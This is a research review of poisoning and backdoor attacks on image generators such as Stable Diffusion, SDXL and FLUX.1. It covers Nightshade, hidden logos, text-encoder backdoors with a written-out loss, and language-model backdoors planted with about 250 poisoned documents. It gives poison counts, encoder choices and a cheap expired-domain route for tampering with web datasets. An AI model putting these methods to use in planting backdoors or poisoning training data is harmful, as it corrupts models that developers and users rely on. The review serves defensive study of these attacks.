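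The invisible change mainly hides the poison, and Nightshade needs few images because its poison is so uniform. Ordinary web pictures of dogs differ so much in subject, angle and caption that their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out. Nightshade's captions all centre on the target word, and its pictures are all altered towards typical images of the same wrong concept, so their effects add up. Shan and colleagues also built poison with the perturbations of Glaze, their group's earlier tool for protecting artists against style imitation. That attack needed 800 pictures, about as many as plain mislabelled pairs.

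Nightshade had a success rate of 70 to 80% with 50 poisoned images, and with 200 it exceeded 84% on all four models. Even with 25, when the model still generated the correct concept some of the time, people rated only 40% of those correct outputs as usable.

The attack also worked on prompts more varied than the short templates that Wu and colleagues tried. On SDXL with 200 poisoned images, it succeeded 89 to 91% of the time with prompts for a dog in a rainforest, a dog seen from behind, a dog in the style of Van Gogh and a blue dog. Further training removed little of the effect. A copy of Stable Diffusion v2 poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean images.

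Wu and colleagues had stopped their poison from spreading to dogs by adding one correct dog picture, which suggested that a larger and more varied training set would contain the damage. Nightshade's results only partly support that, because clean data protected unrelated words but did little for near-synonyms such as "puppy". Shan and colleagues trained SDXL on 100 poisoned pictures together with the 100,000 clean ones, then tested nouns at increasing distances from the target in CLIP's text space. The success rate was 85% for the target itself, 76% for its closest neighbours, 69% for the next group and 22% for the one after that. For the roughly 1,900 most distant nouns it was 5%, which is no worse than a clean model.

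When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, with 100 images each, FID on everyday scenes rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and images for untargeted prompts also got worse. With 500 or more concepts, the output looked like random noise. But the 250 attacks together used 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the training set was poisoned, and that much bad data would cause problems even without Nightshade.

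### Four models, one with a T5 encoder

An artist does not know which model will train on a poisoned picture. Shan and colleagues therefore made the poison with one model and trained each of the others on it, using 200 pictures. These are the success rates according to the CLIP classifier:

| Poison made with | Small model from scratch | Stable Diffusion v2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
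| Small model from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The poison was somewhat less effective on models other than the one used to make it, but the lowest success rate was still 72%. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, which Shan and colleagues attribute to SDXL being the better model.

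DeepFloyd is the most informative of the four for newer generators. Shan and colleagues chose it for its different architecture and do not name its text encoder, but its developers built it around T5-XXL, a language model that Stable Diffusion 3 also uses to encode text. Poisoning it succeeded 79 to 90% of the time, so using T5 does not by itself protect a generator. However, DeepFloyd still has a U-Net, and Shan and colleagues only briefly updated it on web data.

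The results in the DeepFloyd column are also hard to explain. Shan and colleagues tuned their faint perturbation to Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but DeepFloyd has no autoencoder. It generates pixels directly, starting from a very small picture, and shrinking the images to that size makes it even less clear why the perturbation would still work. The perturbation may affect something more general than the autoencoder, or part of the effect may come from the pictures and captions in some other way. It is difficult to choose between these explanations without a rerun on DeepFloyd.

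### Perturbations and the image encoder

A mislabelled image-caption pair works only while the false caption stays attached, so recaptioning can break it. A Nightshade picture has a true caption and misleads the model through altered pixels. It works only if the developer's image encoder, the half of the autoencoder that compresses a picture, encodes an altered picture of a dog, for example, as something like a cat.

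Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They retrained only the encoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, on 100,000 pictures, so that small changes to a picture would no longer move its latent very far. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures with varying amounts of Nightshade poison. With the standard encoder, the attack succeeded easily even at low shares of poison. With the retrained encoder, its success stayed low, even when the poison was strong enough for people to plainly see the alterations. In one example, the attack was meant to make the model draw a car for "cake", but with the retrained encoder the poisoned model still drew a cake.

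In that setting, the encoder was therefore enough to determine the outcome. But Lee and colleagues trained theirs specifically to resist such changes, and the 16-channel encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 were not designed to do that. A pattern made for the old encoder may fail on these newer ones, but one made for them could work as well as before.

Research on protective perturbations bears on both possibilities. These are invisible changes, like those Glaze makes, that people add to their own photos or artwork to disrupt later editing or fine-tuning. *CAT* (2025) compares nine methods for making them and finds that all nine distort a picture's latent more than random noise of the same strength does. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), perturbations became much less effective when the method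 that makes them could not exploit the image encoder.

Perturbations made for one version of Stable Diffusion carry over well to its close relatives. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a single pattern, trained on version 1.5, that spoils edits of any picture it is added to. Edits made with and without the pattern were compared using LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look. The score was 0.606 on version 1.5, 0.605 on version 1.4 and 0.660 on version 2.0. It fell to 0.527 on InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions.

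*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper drop in transfer between models. Six kinds of perturbation made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted edits about as much on version 2.0, but five newer editing systems, including Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit and ChatGPT-4o, edited protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones. The evidence for the newer systems is example pictures, not scores. Zhao and colleagues then made new perturbations directly against Step1X-Edit, a diffusion transformer, using the three methods that do not rely on parts found only in a U-Net. These badly distorted the edits, with an FID of 118 to 126 against edits of the clean pictures.

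Old perturbations thus tend to fail on new generators, but the technique still works once someone adapts it. Pictures treated with the 2023 version of Nightshade might therefore have little effect on a model trained with a 16-channel encoder, and an updated version could restore the effect. Both are inferences from image editing, which passes one protected picture through a finished model. Poisoning has to change the model's weights, and a distortion strong enough to spoil an edit may not teach a model anything consistent.

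There appears to be no published test of Nightshade itself on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. Work on related protective tools has also stayed with older models. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, November 2026) compares a new method with nine others. It evaluates the new method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, and describes U-Net latent diffusion models as the setting that all nine share.

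### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

Developers train newer generators on very large datasets. This makes an attack harder if it must poison a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset makes the attack easier because there are more places to plant them.

Shan and colleagues tested one case of this by adding more and more clean pictures related to the target concept to their from-scratch model's training data and counting how many Nightshade pictures it took to reach 90% success. The number rose in proportion to the clean data, averaging 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for a concept with 986,000 related pictures, the average for the finished models, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures, two hundred times the roughly 100 for which Nightshade is known.

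The low figure for SDXL does not contradict this, because SDXL had already been trained on those 986,000 images before it was trained on the poisoned ones. Only the 2% result applies to pretraining, and it came from a model trained on about a million images.

Experiments on language models suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for 72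 models in all.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeable damage, and the poisoned models showed rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

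Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and varying the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% had little effect. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They attribute this to larger models learning a pattern from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution.

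The two findings are consistent if the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how much clean data contradicts the poison. A trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so extra clean data doesn't teach the model a different response to it. The word "dog" occurs in a steady share of captions, so every new batch of web data adds more correct pictures of dogs. A backdoor with a rare trigger would then need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, while an attack on a common word would need more as the dataset grows. Nobody designed either experiment to test this explanation, and comparing a rare trigger with a common word in the same image model would be a better test.

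### A model trained on 400 million pictures

The largest pretraining experiment with pictures and captions concerns CLIP. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) first asked how an attacker would get bad data into a training set. Many image datasets, including the LAION collections, are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains that anyone can buy. For about 60 dollars, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M. The buyer could change the pictures but not the captions, which the dataset's publishers had already fixed.

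To find out whether this would be enough, they simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset, then trained a CLIP model on it for 32 passes. Attempts to make the model assign one chosen picture to a wrong category succeeded 60% of the time. In a second test, attempts to make a chosen picture count as unsafe under Stable Diffusion's safety filter succeeded more than 90% of the time.

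Carlini and colleagues tried only one dataset size and one amount of poison for this experiment, so their result cannot show whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed percentage. The attack still worked on a dataset more than a hundred times larger than the roughly three million pictures used in earlier work, which is at least consistent with a fixed number. Their target was also a single picture, so the model had to learn only one exception and could leave the rest of the category unchanged, whereas Nightshade has to change what a model draws for a word in every prompt that contains it. Yao and colleagues reached success rates of up to 95.83% against CLIP when the attacker could also write the captions, and their poisoning target was again a single picture.

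### Whether this holds for pretraining a diffusion transformer

Neither the language models nor CLIP generate pictures, so both can support a claim about Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 only by analogy.

There is a reasonable case for the analogy. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern across several model families, three behaviours, and both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one set-up. The newer image generators are also transformers, and they also learn by small weight updates on random batches of data. The CLIP result shows that one poisoned picture in 400,000 can matter in a model trained on web pictures and captions, the same kind of data that Stable Diffusion's developers used. This evidence counts against assuming that a billion training pictures make poisoning hopeless.

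The objections mostly concern how hard the poisoned behaviour is to learn. Gibberish is easy because almost any random output will do, whereas a backdoor in an image generator usually has to produce a particular object or style. Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviours need more examples. Training also differs. A diffusion or rectified flow model trains on each picture at one random noise level at a time, so a poisoned picture affects only part of the path from noise to image each time it is used. Learning the whole path may take more repetitions than learning to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

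Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training set. Filtering and recaptioning like those used for Stable Diffusion 3 could remove many poisoned images or change their captions before training. Later training on clean data could weaken the effect of those that remain. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor faded slowly as clean pretraining continued, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

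The image experiments are weak counterevidence because few of them involve pretraining. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned feedback data for image generators, reports that poisoning attacks with mislabelled pairs were still mostly limited to fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues did train a model from scratch, but on a million images, a thousandth of the number used for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

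The language-model result makes it plausible that a few hundred or a few thousand examples could plant a backdoor with a rare trigger in a large diffusion transformer during pretraining, if they got through the filters. It does not support the idea that a hundred pictures could change what such a model draws for "dog". For common words, the 2% result is more relevant, and it suggests that tens of thousands of pictures would be needed. Each estimate extrapolates across a change of model type or a thousandfold change in data, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

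A smaller version of the missing experiment would not need much compute. Shan and colleagues trained their from-scratch model in eight days on one GPU. A laboratory could train small diffusion transformers on one, five and twenty million images, add the same few hundred poisoned examples to each dataset, and run the test once with a rare trigger and once with a common word. If the success rate stayed level for the rare trigger but fell for the common word as the dataset grew, that would support what existing results suggest, which is that the number of poisoned images needed depends on the competing clean data.

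## Logos hidden in training images, tested on Stable Diffusion and FLUX

Researchers have not yet published a test of poisoned pretraining on a large diffusion transformer, but they have fine-tuned one on poisoned images. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the same poisoning method to two U-Net models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and to the transformer FLUX.1. All three learned to add a chosen logo to images even when the prompt did not ask for one.

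The attacker in this study wants free advertising. They take attractive pictures, add a small logo to them, for instance on a backpack, and share the collection on a site such as Hugging Face. Someone downloads it and fine-tunes a model on it. The attacker never handles the model, and the logo can appear for any prompt, without a trigger.

Wu and colleagues' attack also showed cat memes to people who typed ordinary prompts, but it relied on false captions, which filters can often catch. Jang and colleagues left every caption unchanged, and the captions remained accurate because adding a logo to a backpack doesn't change what the picture shows. The logos changed the score that filters use to compare pictures with captions by only 0.008 on average. People who reviewed 25 poisoned pictures mixed with 25 untouched ones rejected few of the poisoned ones as manipulated, and GPT-4o rejected poisoned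 pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected untouched ones. GPT-4o did better when it saw several pictures at once, because the repeated logo stood out, but it still missed some, and checking a large dataset this way would take a lot of computing.

### Why a pattern that no caption mentions becomes a default

During training, the caption helps a generator separate the picture from noise, but only for the things it names. Sand appears in pictures captioned "beach" and rarely in others, so the model learns to associate sand with that word. A logo that appears in pictures captioned with beaches, cats and kitchens isn't associated with any particular word. The model minimizes its training error by predicting the logo for every caption, so it later draws the logo regardless of the prompt.

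Jang and colleagues first demonstrated this with a toy. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of the toy in various places and styles, with captions that didn't mention it. When they then prompted the model for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture. In a similar known fault, a model taught a new subject from a few photos also learns the background that the photos share.

If this explanation is right, the text encoder matters little, because the attack doesn't tie the logo to any word. Replacing CLIP with T5 should then affect this attack less than one that has to overwrite the meaning of "cat", which makes the logo attack a fairly direct test of the image network.

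If the explanation is right, the attacker also needs a lot of poisoned images. In Nightshade, poisoned dog images compete mainly with correct pictures of dogs and similar animals. Here, the poisoned images compete with every clean picture in the training set, because none of those contain the logo.

### Results on the three models

Jang and colleagues used two fine-tuning sets. One had 3,000 Midjourney images from a public collection, chosen because their busy detail hides a logo better. The other had the 78 cards of a 1920 tarot deck, a typical set for teaching a model an artistic style. They repeated the main experiment with eight invented logos and averaged the results.

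They trained for 20 epochs (complete passes through the training set) on the Midjourney pictures and 50 on the tarot cards. Then they generated 100 pictures from new prompts and used detection software to measure the share that contained the logo, which they call the logo inclusion rate. They also generated four pictures after every epoch and noted when a logo first appeared in any of them.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
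|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney set: inclusion rate | 27.63% | 45.00% | 23.88% |
| Midjourney set: first epoch with a logo | 12.13 | 10.38 | 11.00 |
| Tarot set: inclusion rate | 44.88% | 39.68% | 33.88% |
| Tarot set: first epoch with a logo | 37.13 | 28.00 | 76.75 |

The attack works on FLUX.1, a transformer trained with rectified flow. About a quarter of its pictures contained the logo after training on the Midjourney set, and a third after training on the tarot cards. Jang and colleagues say the logo blends in more clearly and naturally with better models, but they support this only with example pictures.

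The SDXL figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a 100% poisoning share, so the table evidently describes training sets in which every image contained the logo. That is realistic for someone who downloads a ready-made style set from one uploader, but not for a developer who mixes data from many sources.

### Less poison, fewer logos

Jang and colleagues tested lower shares only on SDXL:

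| Measure | 25% of pictures with the logo | 50% with the logo | 100% with the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney set: inclusion rate | 10.50% | 25.63% | 45.00% |
| Midjourney set: first epoch with a logo | 28.00 | 19.50 | 10.38 |
| Tarot set: inclusion rate | 14.25% | 21.25% | 39.68% |
| Tarot set: first epoch with a logo | 82.25 | 42.50 | 28.00 |

In all six cases, the inclusion rate is between 40% and 57% of the poisoned share. This is roughly what one would expect if the model reproduces the logo's frequency in its training data with some loss. Another experiment, in which Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered pictures generated by a poisoned one, also supports this. When about half of those pictures contained the logo, the effect was comparable to that of a half-poisoned dataset.

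The epoch when the logo first appears follows a different pattern. If the Midjourney set stayed at 3,000 pictures, SDXL had trained on poisoned pictures about 31,000 times, counting repeats, before the first logo appeared in the fully poisoned run. The figure was about 29,000 with half the pictures poisoned and 21,000 with a quarter. On the tarot cards, the three figures were roughly 2,200, 1,700 and 1,600. How soon the logo first appears seems to depend mostly on how many times the model has trained on it, while how often it appears later depends on its share of the data. The evidence is thin, since each check used only four pictures.

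A trigger greatly reduced the amount of poison needed. In one version the researchers put the logo only into pictures with "backpack" in the caption. In another they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures, a phrase that many people type into prompts anyway. These are the inclusion rates for SDXL on the Midjourney set:

| Poisoned share | Trigger "4K, high quality" | Trigger "backpack" |
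|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

With a trigger, poisoning 5% of the set, about 150 pictures, had as much effect as poisoning the whole set without one. This fits the idea that an attacker has to outweigh only the clean examples that contradict the poison, since few clean captions contained the trigger.

The FLUX.1 results all come from fully poisoned training sets, so they don't show whether the attack would weaken faster or more slowly on a transformer as clean data is added.

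### What the comparison can support

Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the three models directly because their architecture and resolution differ. The models' ranking also changes with the dataset, which is another reason for caution. SDXL was far ahead on the Midjourney pictures, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the highest rate on the tarot cards. FLUX.1 came last on both, by less than four points on one dataset and almost six on the other.

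The way the researchers made the poison may also have favoured some models. They used SDXL to paint the logos into the pictures, so the poison may suit SDXL particularly well. They had FLUX create the eight logos from written descriptions, so FLUX.1 was learning designs it could already draw.

When the detection software reported a logo, human reviewers and GPT-4o agreed 85% of the time. But the reviewers did not look for logos it had missed, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it can overlook heavily stylised ones. If FLUX.1 does blend the logo more smoothly into the picture's style, FLUX.1's reported rate may be too low.

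The tarot results for FLUX.1 are also hard to reconcile. The first logo appeared at epoch 76.75 on average, yet the inclusion rate of 33.88% is supposed to describe the model after 50 epochs. If a third of all pictures contain a logo, a set of four will include at least one about 80% of the time, so most runs should have shown a logo well before epoch 76. Jang and colleagues do not explain this. The likeliest reason is that the check after each epoch used a single prompt, which may have been a poor one for showing the logo. A few slow logos could also have raised the average, or the FLUX.1 runs may have lasted longer. SDXL has a similar mismatch when a quarter of the cards are poisoned, with a first logo at epoch 82.25 and a rate of 14.25% at epoch 50.

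The gap between 28.00 epochs for SDXL and 76.75 for FLUX.1 is poor evidence that transformers resist this kind of poisoning, because the two models differed by less than one epoch on the Midjourney set.

The result also depends on what the attacker hides. Jang and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide hate symbols instead of logos. They did not test this, but a hate symbol is also a small graphic that the model has to learn and place in an image, so the logo experiment is reasonable evidence that it would work. That evidence does not carry over to explicit images, because they change the whole picture. People reviewing the dataset would notice them, and captions that left the content out would no longer fit.

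### Are stronger models easier to poison?

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) titled their study *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, which would lead one to expect FLUX.1 to be more vulnerable than the older models. In their scenario, an attacker who owns the copyright in a picture wants a company's model to copy it so that they can sue. Each poisoned image contains one element of the picture, has a caption that correctly describes it, and does not closely resemble the original. A prompt that names all the elements then makes the model put them back together. The researchers counted an attack as successful when copy-detection software scored the result above 0.5 for similarity to the original.

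They tested the claim on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned and 20 different target pictures in each of two settings:

| Version | Copies, Pokémon pictures | Copies, Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% |

The later versions were clearly easier to attack than the first two. The first successful copy also came sooner, at epoch 51 for version 1.4 compared with epoch 77 for version 1.1 on the Pokémon set. But all five versions have the same U-Net design, text encoder and training objective, and differ in how long their developers trained them on web pictures. The experiment therefore shows that training one model for longer made this attack easier, but it doesn't test the effect of changing the architecture.

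The differences between the last three versions are also small. Wang and colleagues point out that version 1.5 scored slightly lower than 1.4, consistent with an independent ranking of the models. With 20 target pictures per setting, a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

Their explanation is that the attack needs a model that can combine several things named in one prompt, which better models do better. That might carry over to newer generators, which are good at combining objects, but only for attacks that need this skill, and learning a logo from repetition doesn't need it. In the tarot experiment, the inclusion rate fell with each newer model, from 44.88% to 39.68% to 33.88%, although the models differ in too many ways for this to refute the claim.

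Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on increasing amounts of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed, at an average of 118. The rate of copies fell from 25.17% with 5,000 clean pictures to 15.67% with 10,000, 4.62% with 30,000 and 1.13% with 60,000. The abstract mentions success at a poisoning share of 0.20%, which corresponds to the 1.13% rate.

The share of poisoned pictures seems to have mattered more than their number. In another test, Wang and colleagues mixed only 36 of the poisoned pictures with 10,000 clean ones, a share of 0.36%, and 3.73% of the outputs were copies. The run with 118 poisoned and 30,000 clean pictures had a share of 0.40% and a copy rate of 4.62%, so about three times as many poisoned pictures had almost the same effect when the clean data also tripled. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where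 a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough. Their trigger was a rare phrase, whereas Wang and colleagues' trigger prompts are plain descriptions whose words also occur in clean captions.

### Ten mislabelled pairs on FLUX

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of ordinary dirty-label poison on a transformer in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1 with a LoRA on ten poisoned pairs and three clean ones. The trigger was an everyday word, such as "hand" in "an image of a banana and a hand", and was meant to make the model produce one particular picture: a detailed image of fruit, vehicles or mammals, a chessboard, or a plain yellow square.

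Their own method adds faint changes to the target picture that make CLIP judge it a better match for the prompt. They compared this with the same pairs left unaltered, which is close to what Wu and colleagues did with the memes. The table averages their results over three prompts, with ten generated pictures for each:

| Target | Poisoned pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
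| Detailed picture | Unaltered | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| Detailed picture | Altered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chessboard | Unaltered | 30% | 13% | 0% |
| Chessboard | Altered | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| Yellow square | Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yellow square | Altered | 63% | 53% | 57% |

With a detailed picture as the target, unaltered pairs worked about as well on FLUX.1 as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the chessboard as the target, they failed on FLUX.1 and worked some of the time on the older models. Dai and colleagues suggest that a detailed picture is easier to learn because it resembles images the model already knows. The settings, including the poisoned data and learning rate, were much the same for all three models, so this comparison is better controlled than the one with logos.

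The success rate is a weak measure, though, because a picture counted as a success if its CLIP similarity to the target was higher than to the clean model's picture, even if it didn't look much like the target. Five people also rated the triggered pictures from 1 to 5, with higher scores for pictures that matched their prompts less. For the fruit target on FLUX.1, unaltered pairs had a CLIP success rate of 70% but an average human rating of only 1.76, so most of those pictures still showed what the prompt asked for. With altered pairs the rating was 4.76. Averaged over the three detailed targets, the ratings for unaltered pairs were 4.07 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 4.68 for SDXL and 3.48 for FLUX.1, so by this measure the attack with unaltered pairs was weakest on FLUX.1, the transformer.

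The altered pairs helped a lot on FLUX.1, which is surprising because CLIP supplies only a pooled summary of the prompt there. Random noise of similar strength had almost no effect with the chessboard, so the specific changes must matter, but it isn't clear how they affect the generator. Ordinary pictures got only slightly worse, with FID rising by about two points for both SDXL and FLUX.1.

The attacker in this study runs the fine-tuning, and ten of the thirteen training pairs were poisoned. Dai and colleagues did not test how many poisoned pairs an attack on FLUX.1 would need among thousands of clean ones. They name explicit and violent pictures as possible targets but tested only harmless ones.

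### Unsafe targets

No published study appears to have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or Qwen-Image, a transformer model from Alibaba, on poisoned pairs so that harmless prompts produce hateful or explicit pictures, though some recent work comes close.

In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, of the kind people share online. Their targets included unsafe categories. The trigger was a phrase such as "cool car", while "car" on its own still had to produce cars. When they only trained a LoRA on a set with 30% poisoned images, the attack succeeded just 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL, because the two phrases have similar vectors and the clean images counteracted the poisoned ones. The success rate rose to 99.8% and 99.6% when they also trained the text encoders to give the trigger phrase the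 meaning of the target.

Those figures show that results for plain poison depend heavily on the set-up, since Dai and colleagues' unaltered pairs reached 67% or more with a detailed target. Lyu and colleagues' fix may also be harder to apply to FLUX.1. They changed CLIP encoders, but FLUX.1 gets most of its information about the prompt from T5, so an attacker would probably have to retrain that much larger encoder as well.

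Two other recent attacks depend on parts of the U-Net. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains only 18 million of Stable Diffusion's 1,066 million parameters, all in the U-Net's upsampling blocks, and reports success rates above 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, version 2.1 and the community model Realistic Vision. A diffusion transformer keeps its image tokens at one resolution and has no such blocks, so an attacker would first have to find out which layers to train instead. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) poisons no data. It edits the cross-attention weights that bring the text into the U-Net, and was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 process text and image tokens in one joint attention operation, so this edit cannot be applied to them unchanged.

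Explicit targets do appear in work on ControlNet, an add-on network that lets users guide a picture with an outline or a pose. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned its training data so that a faint pattern in the guiding image led to explicit output. A person who only types a prompt would never trigger this attack. Chen and colleagues attacked the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3, so their result does not show how the image generator responds to poisoned pictures.

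Hateful memes are closer than explicit pictures to what researchers have already made FLUX.1 learn. A meme is a distinctive graphic, like a logo, and Dai and colleagues showed that a transformer can attach one detailed picture to an ordinary word after training on ten examples. For explicit pictures, the main evidence is still that Briglia and colleagues could steer FLUX.1 into drawing nudity without any poisoned pictures.

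## Tampered text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

An attacker who tampers with a text encoder can change what a generator draws without supplying any training data. The image network is unchanged, but it receives vectors for a different prompt. Because the attacker edits the encoder's weights after training, the developer's filters, rewritten captions and billion training pictures offer no protection. A successful encoder attack is therefore not evidence that poisoned training pairs would work on the same model.

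The attacker has to get someone to use the altered encoder, but people often download encoders separately. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of encoder attacks, reports 114,700 downloads for the most popular text encoder on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and their parts.

### The single encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting altered only CLIP, the one text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They made two identical copies of it, kept one (the teacher) fixed, and trained the other (the student) on captions from the web. They trained the student to stay close to the teacher's vectors when a caption had no trigger, and to match the teacher's vectors for a prompt the attacker chose when the caption contained the trigger.

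The training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = U + β · B

U, which keeps normal behaviour intact, is the average of d(E(w), E′(w)) over ordinary captions w, where E is the teacher and E′ the student. B, which installs the backdoor, is the average of d(E(y), E′(v + t)) over captions v, where y is the attacker's prompt and v + t is the caption with the trigger t inserted. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lower when two vectors point in more similar directions. The weight β sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour, and the researchers used 0.1.

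If y is the same for every caption, the trigger replaces the whole picture. If y is the original caption with one word swapped for a style or attribute, the trigger changes that aspect and leaves most of the picture the same.

Installing one backdoor took less than two minutes on one GPU. An encoder with 32 backdoors still responded reliably to each trigger, although the picture sometimes kept content from the original prompt. Struppek and colleagues also put that encoder, unchanged, into an image search engine, where triggered queries returned pictures close to the attacker's targets. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a U-Net, or on any image generator. It was still unclear how the attack would affect newer models, in which two or three encoders process the same prompt, if the attacker had changed only some of them.

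### Which of three encoders an attacker has to change

Chen and colleagues answered this for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They trained a backdoored copy of each encoder separately, using the same loss with β raised to 0.9, and generated pictures with every combination of clean and altered encoders. The trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin letter. They tried four kinds of change and looked for the smallest set of encoders that worked as well as altering all three:

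| What the trigger changes | Example | Smallest sufficient set | Success with that set | Success with adapters on that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | Any prompt gives a white teapot | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 98% | 99% |
| Style | The picture becomes pixel art | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% |
| One object | A dog becomes a bird | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% |
| An action | Pointing at an animal becomes holding it | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% |

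Replacing the whole scene was the only task that required altering T5-XXL. Altering any single encoder was not enough. Altering both CLIP models reached 70.0%, and altering T5-XXL as well raised that to 98.0%.

Attacks that changed an action succeeded at most about 77% of the time, even with all three encoders altered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the image network partly determines how two figures interact. Their similarity scores support this. The triggered pictures matched the target action with an average score of about 23, the same as the clean model's reference score, which apparently comes from pictures of the target prompt. The attack may therefore produce the new action as well as asking for it directly would, and the remaining failures may come from the image network or from the judge, a model that answered a yes/no question about each picture.

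A question-answering model assessed scenes and actions, while classifiers trained for the purpose assessed styles and objects. The scene and style tests used only 50 captions, so a difference of two or three points means little, but the 28-point gain from adding T5 is too large to attribute to the small sample.

### Why changing some of the encoders is enough

Part of the explanation is that Esser and colleagues randomly switched off encoders during training. If they switched each one off independently, all three were on in only about 15% of training steps, and T5 was missing in almost half. The image network had to learn to generate images from the remaining encoders, so it can't depend on all three giving consistent signals.

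That does not fully explain the results, because training with missing encoders never exposed the image network to encoders that disagree. The encoders left on during training always received the same caption. When an attack alters only some encoders, the clean ones still supply vectors for the original prompt while the altered ones supply vectors for the attacker's.

The degree of conflict between the altered CLIP and the clean T5 seems to explain much of the pattern. A caption about a dog on a sofa usually doesn't mention painting style, so the altered CLIP can add "pixel art" without conflicting with T5. Replacing the scene with a teapot conflicts with everything T5 still conveys about the dog and the sofa. This is an inference from the four tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not measure the conflict directly.

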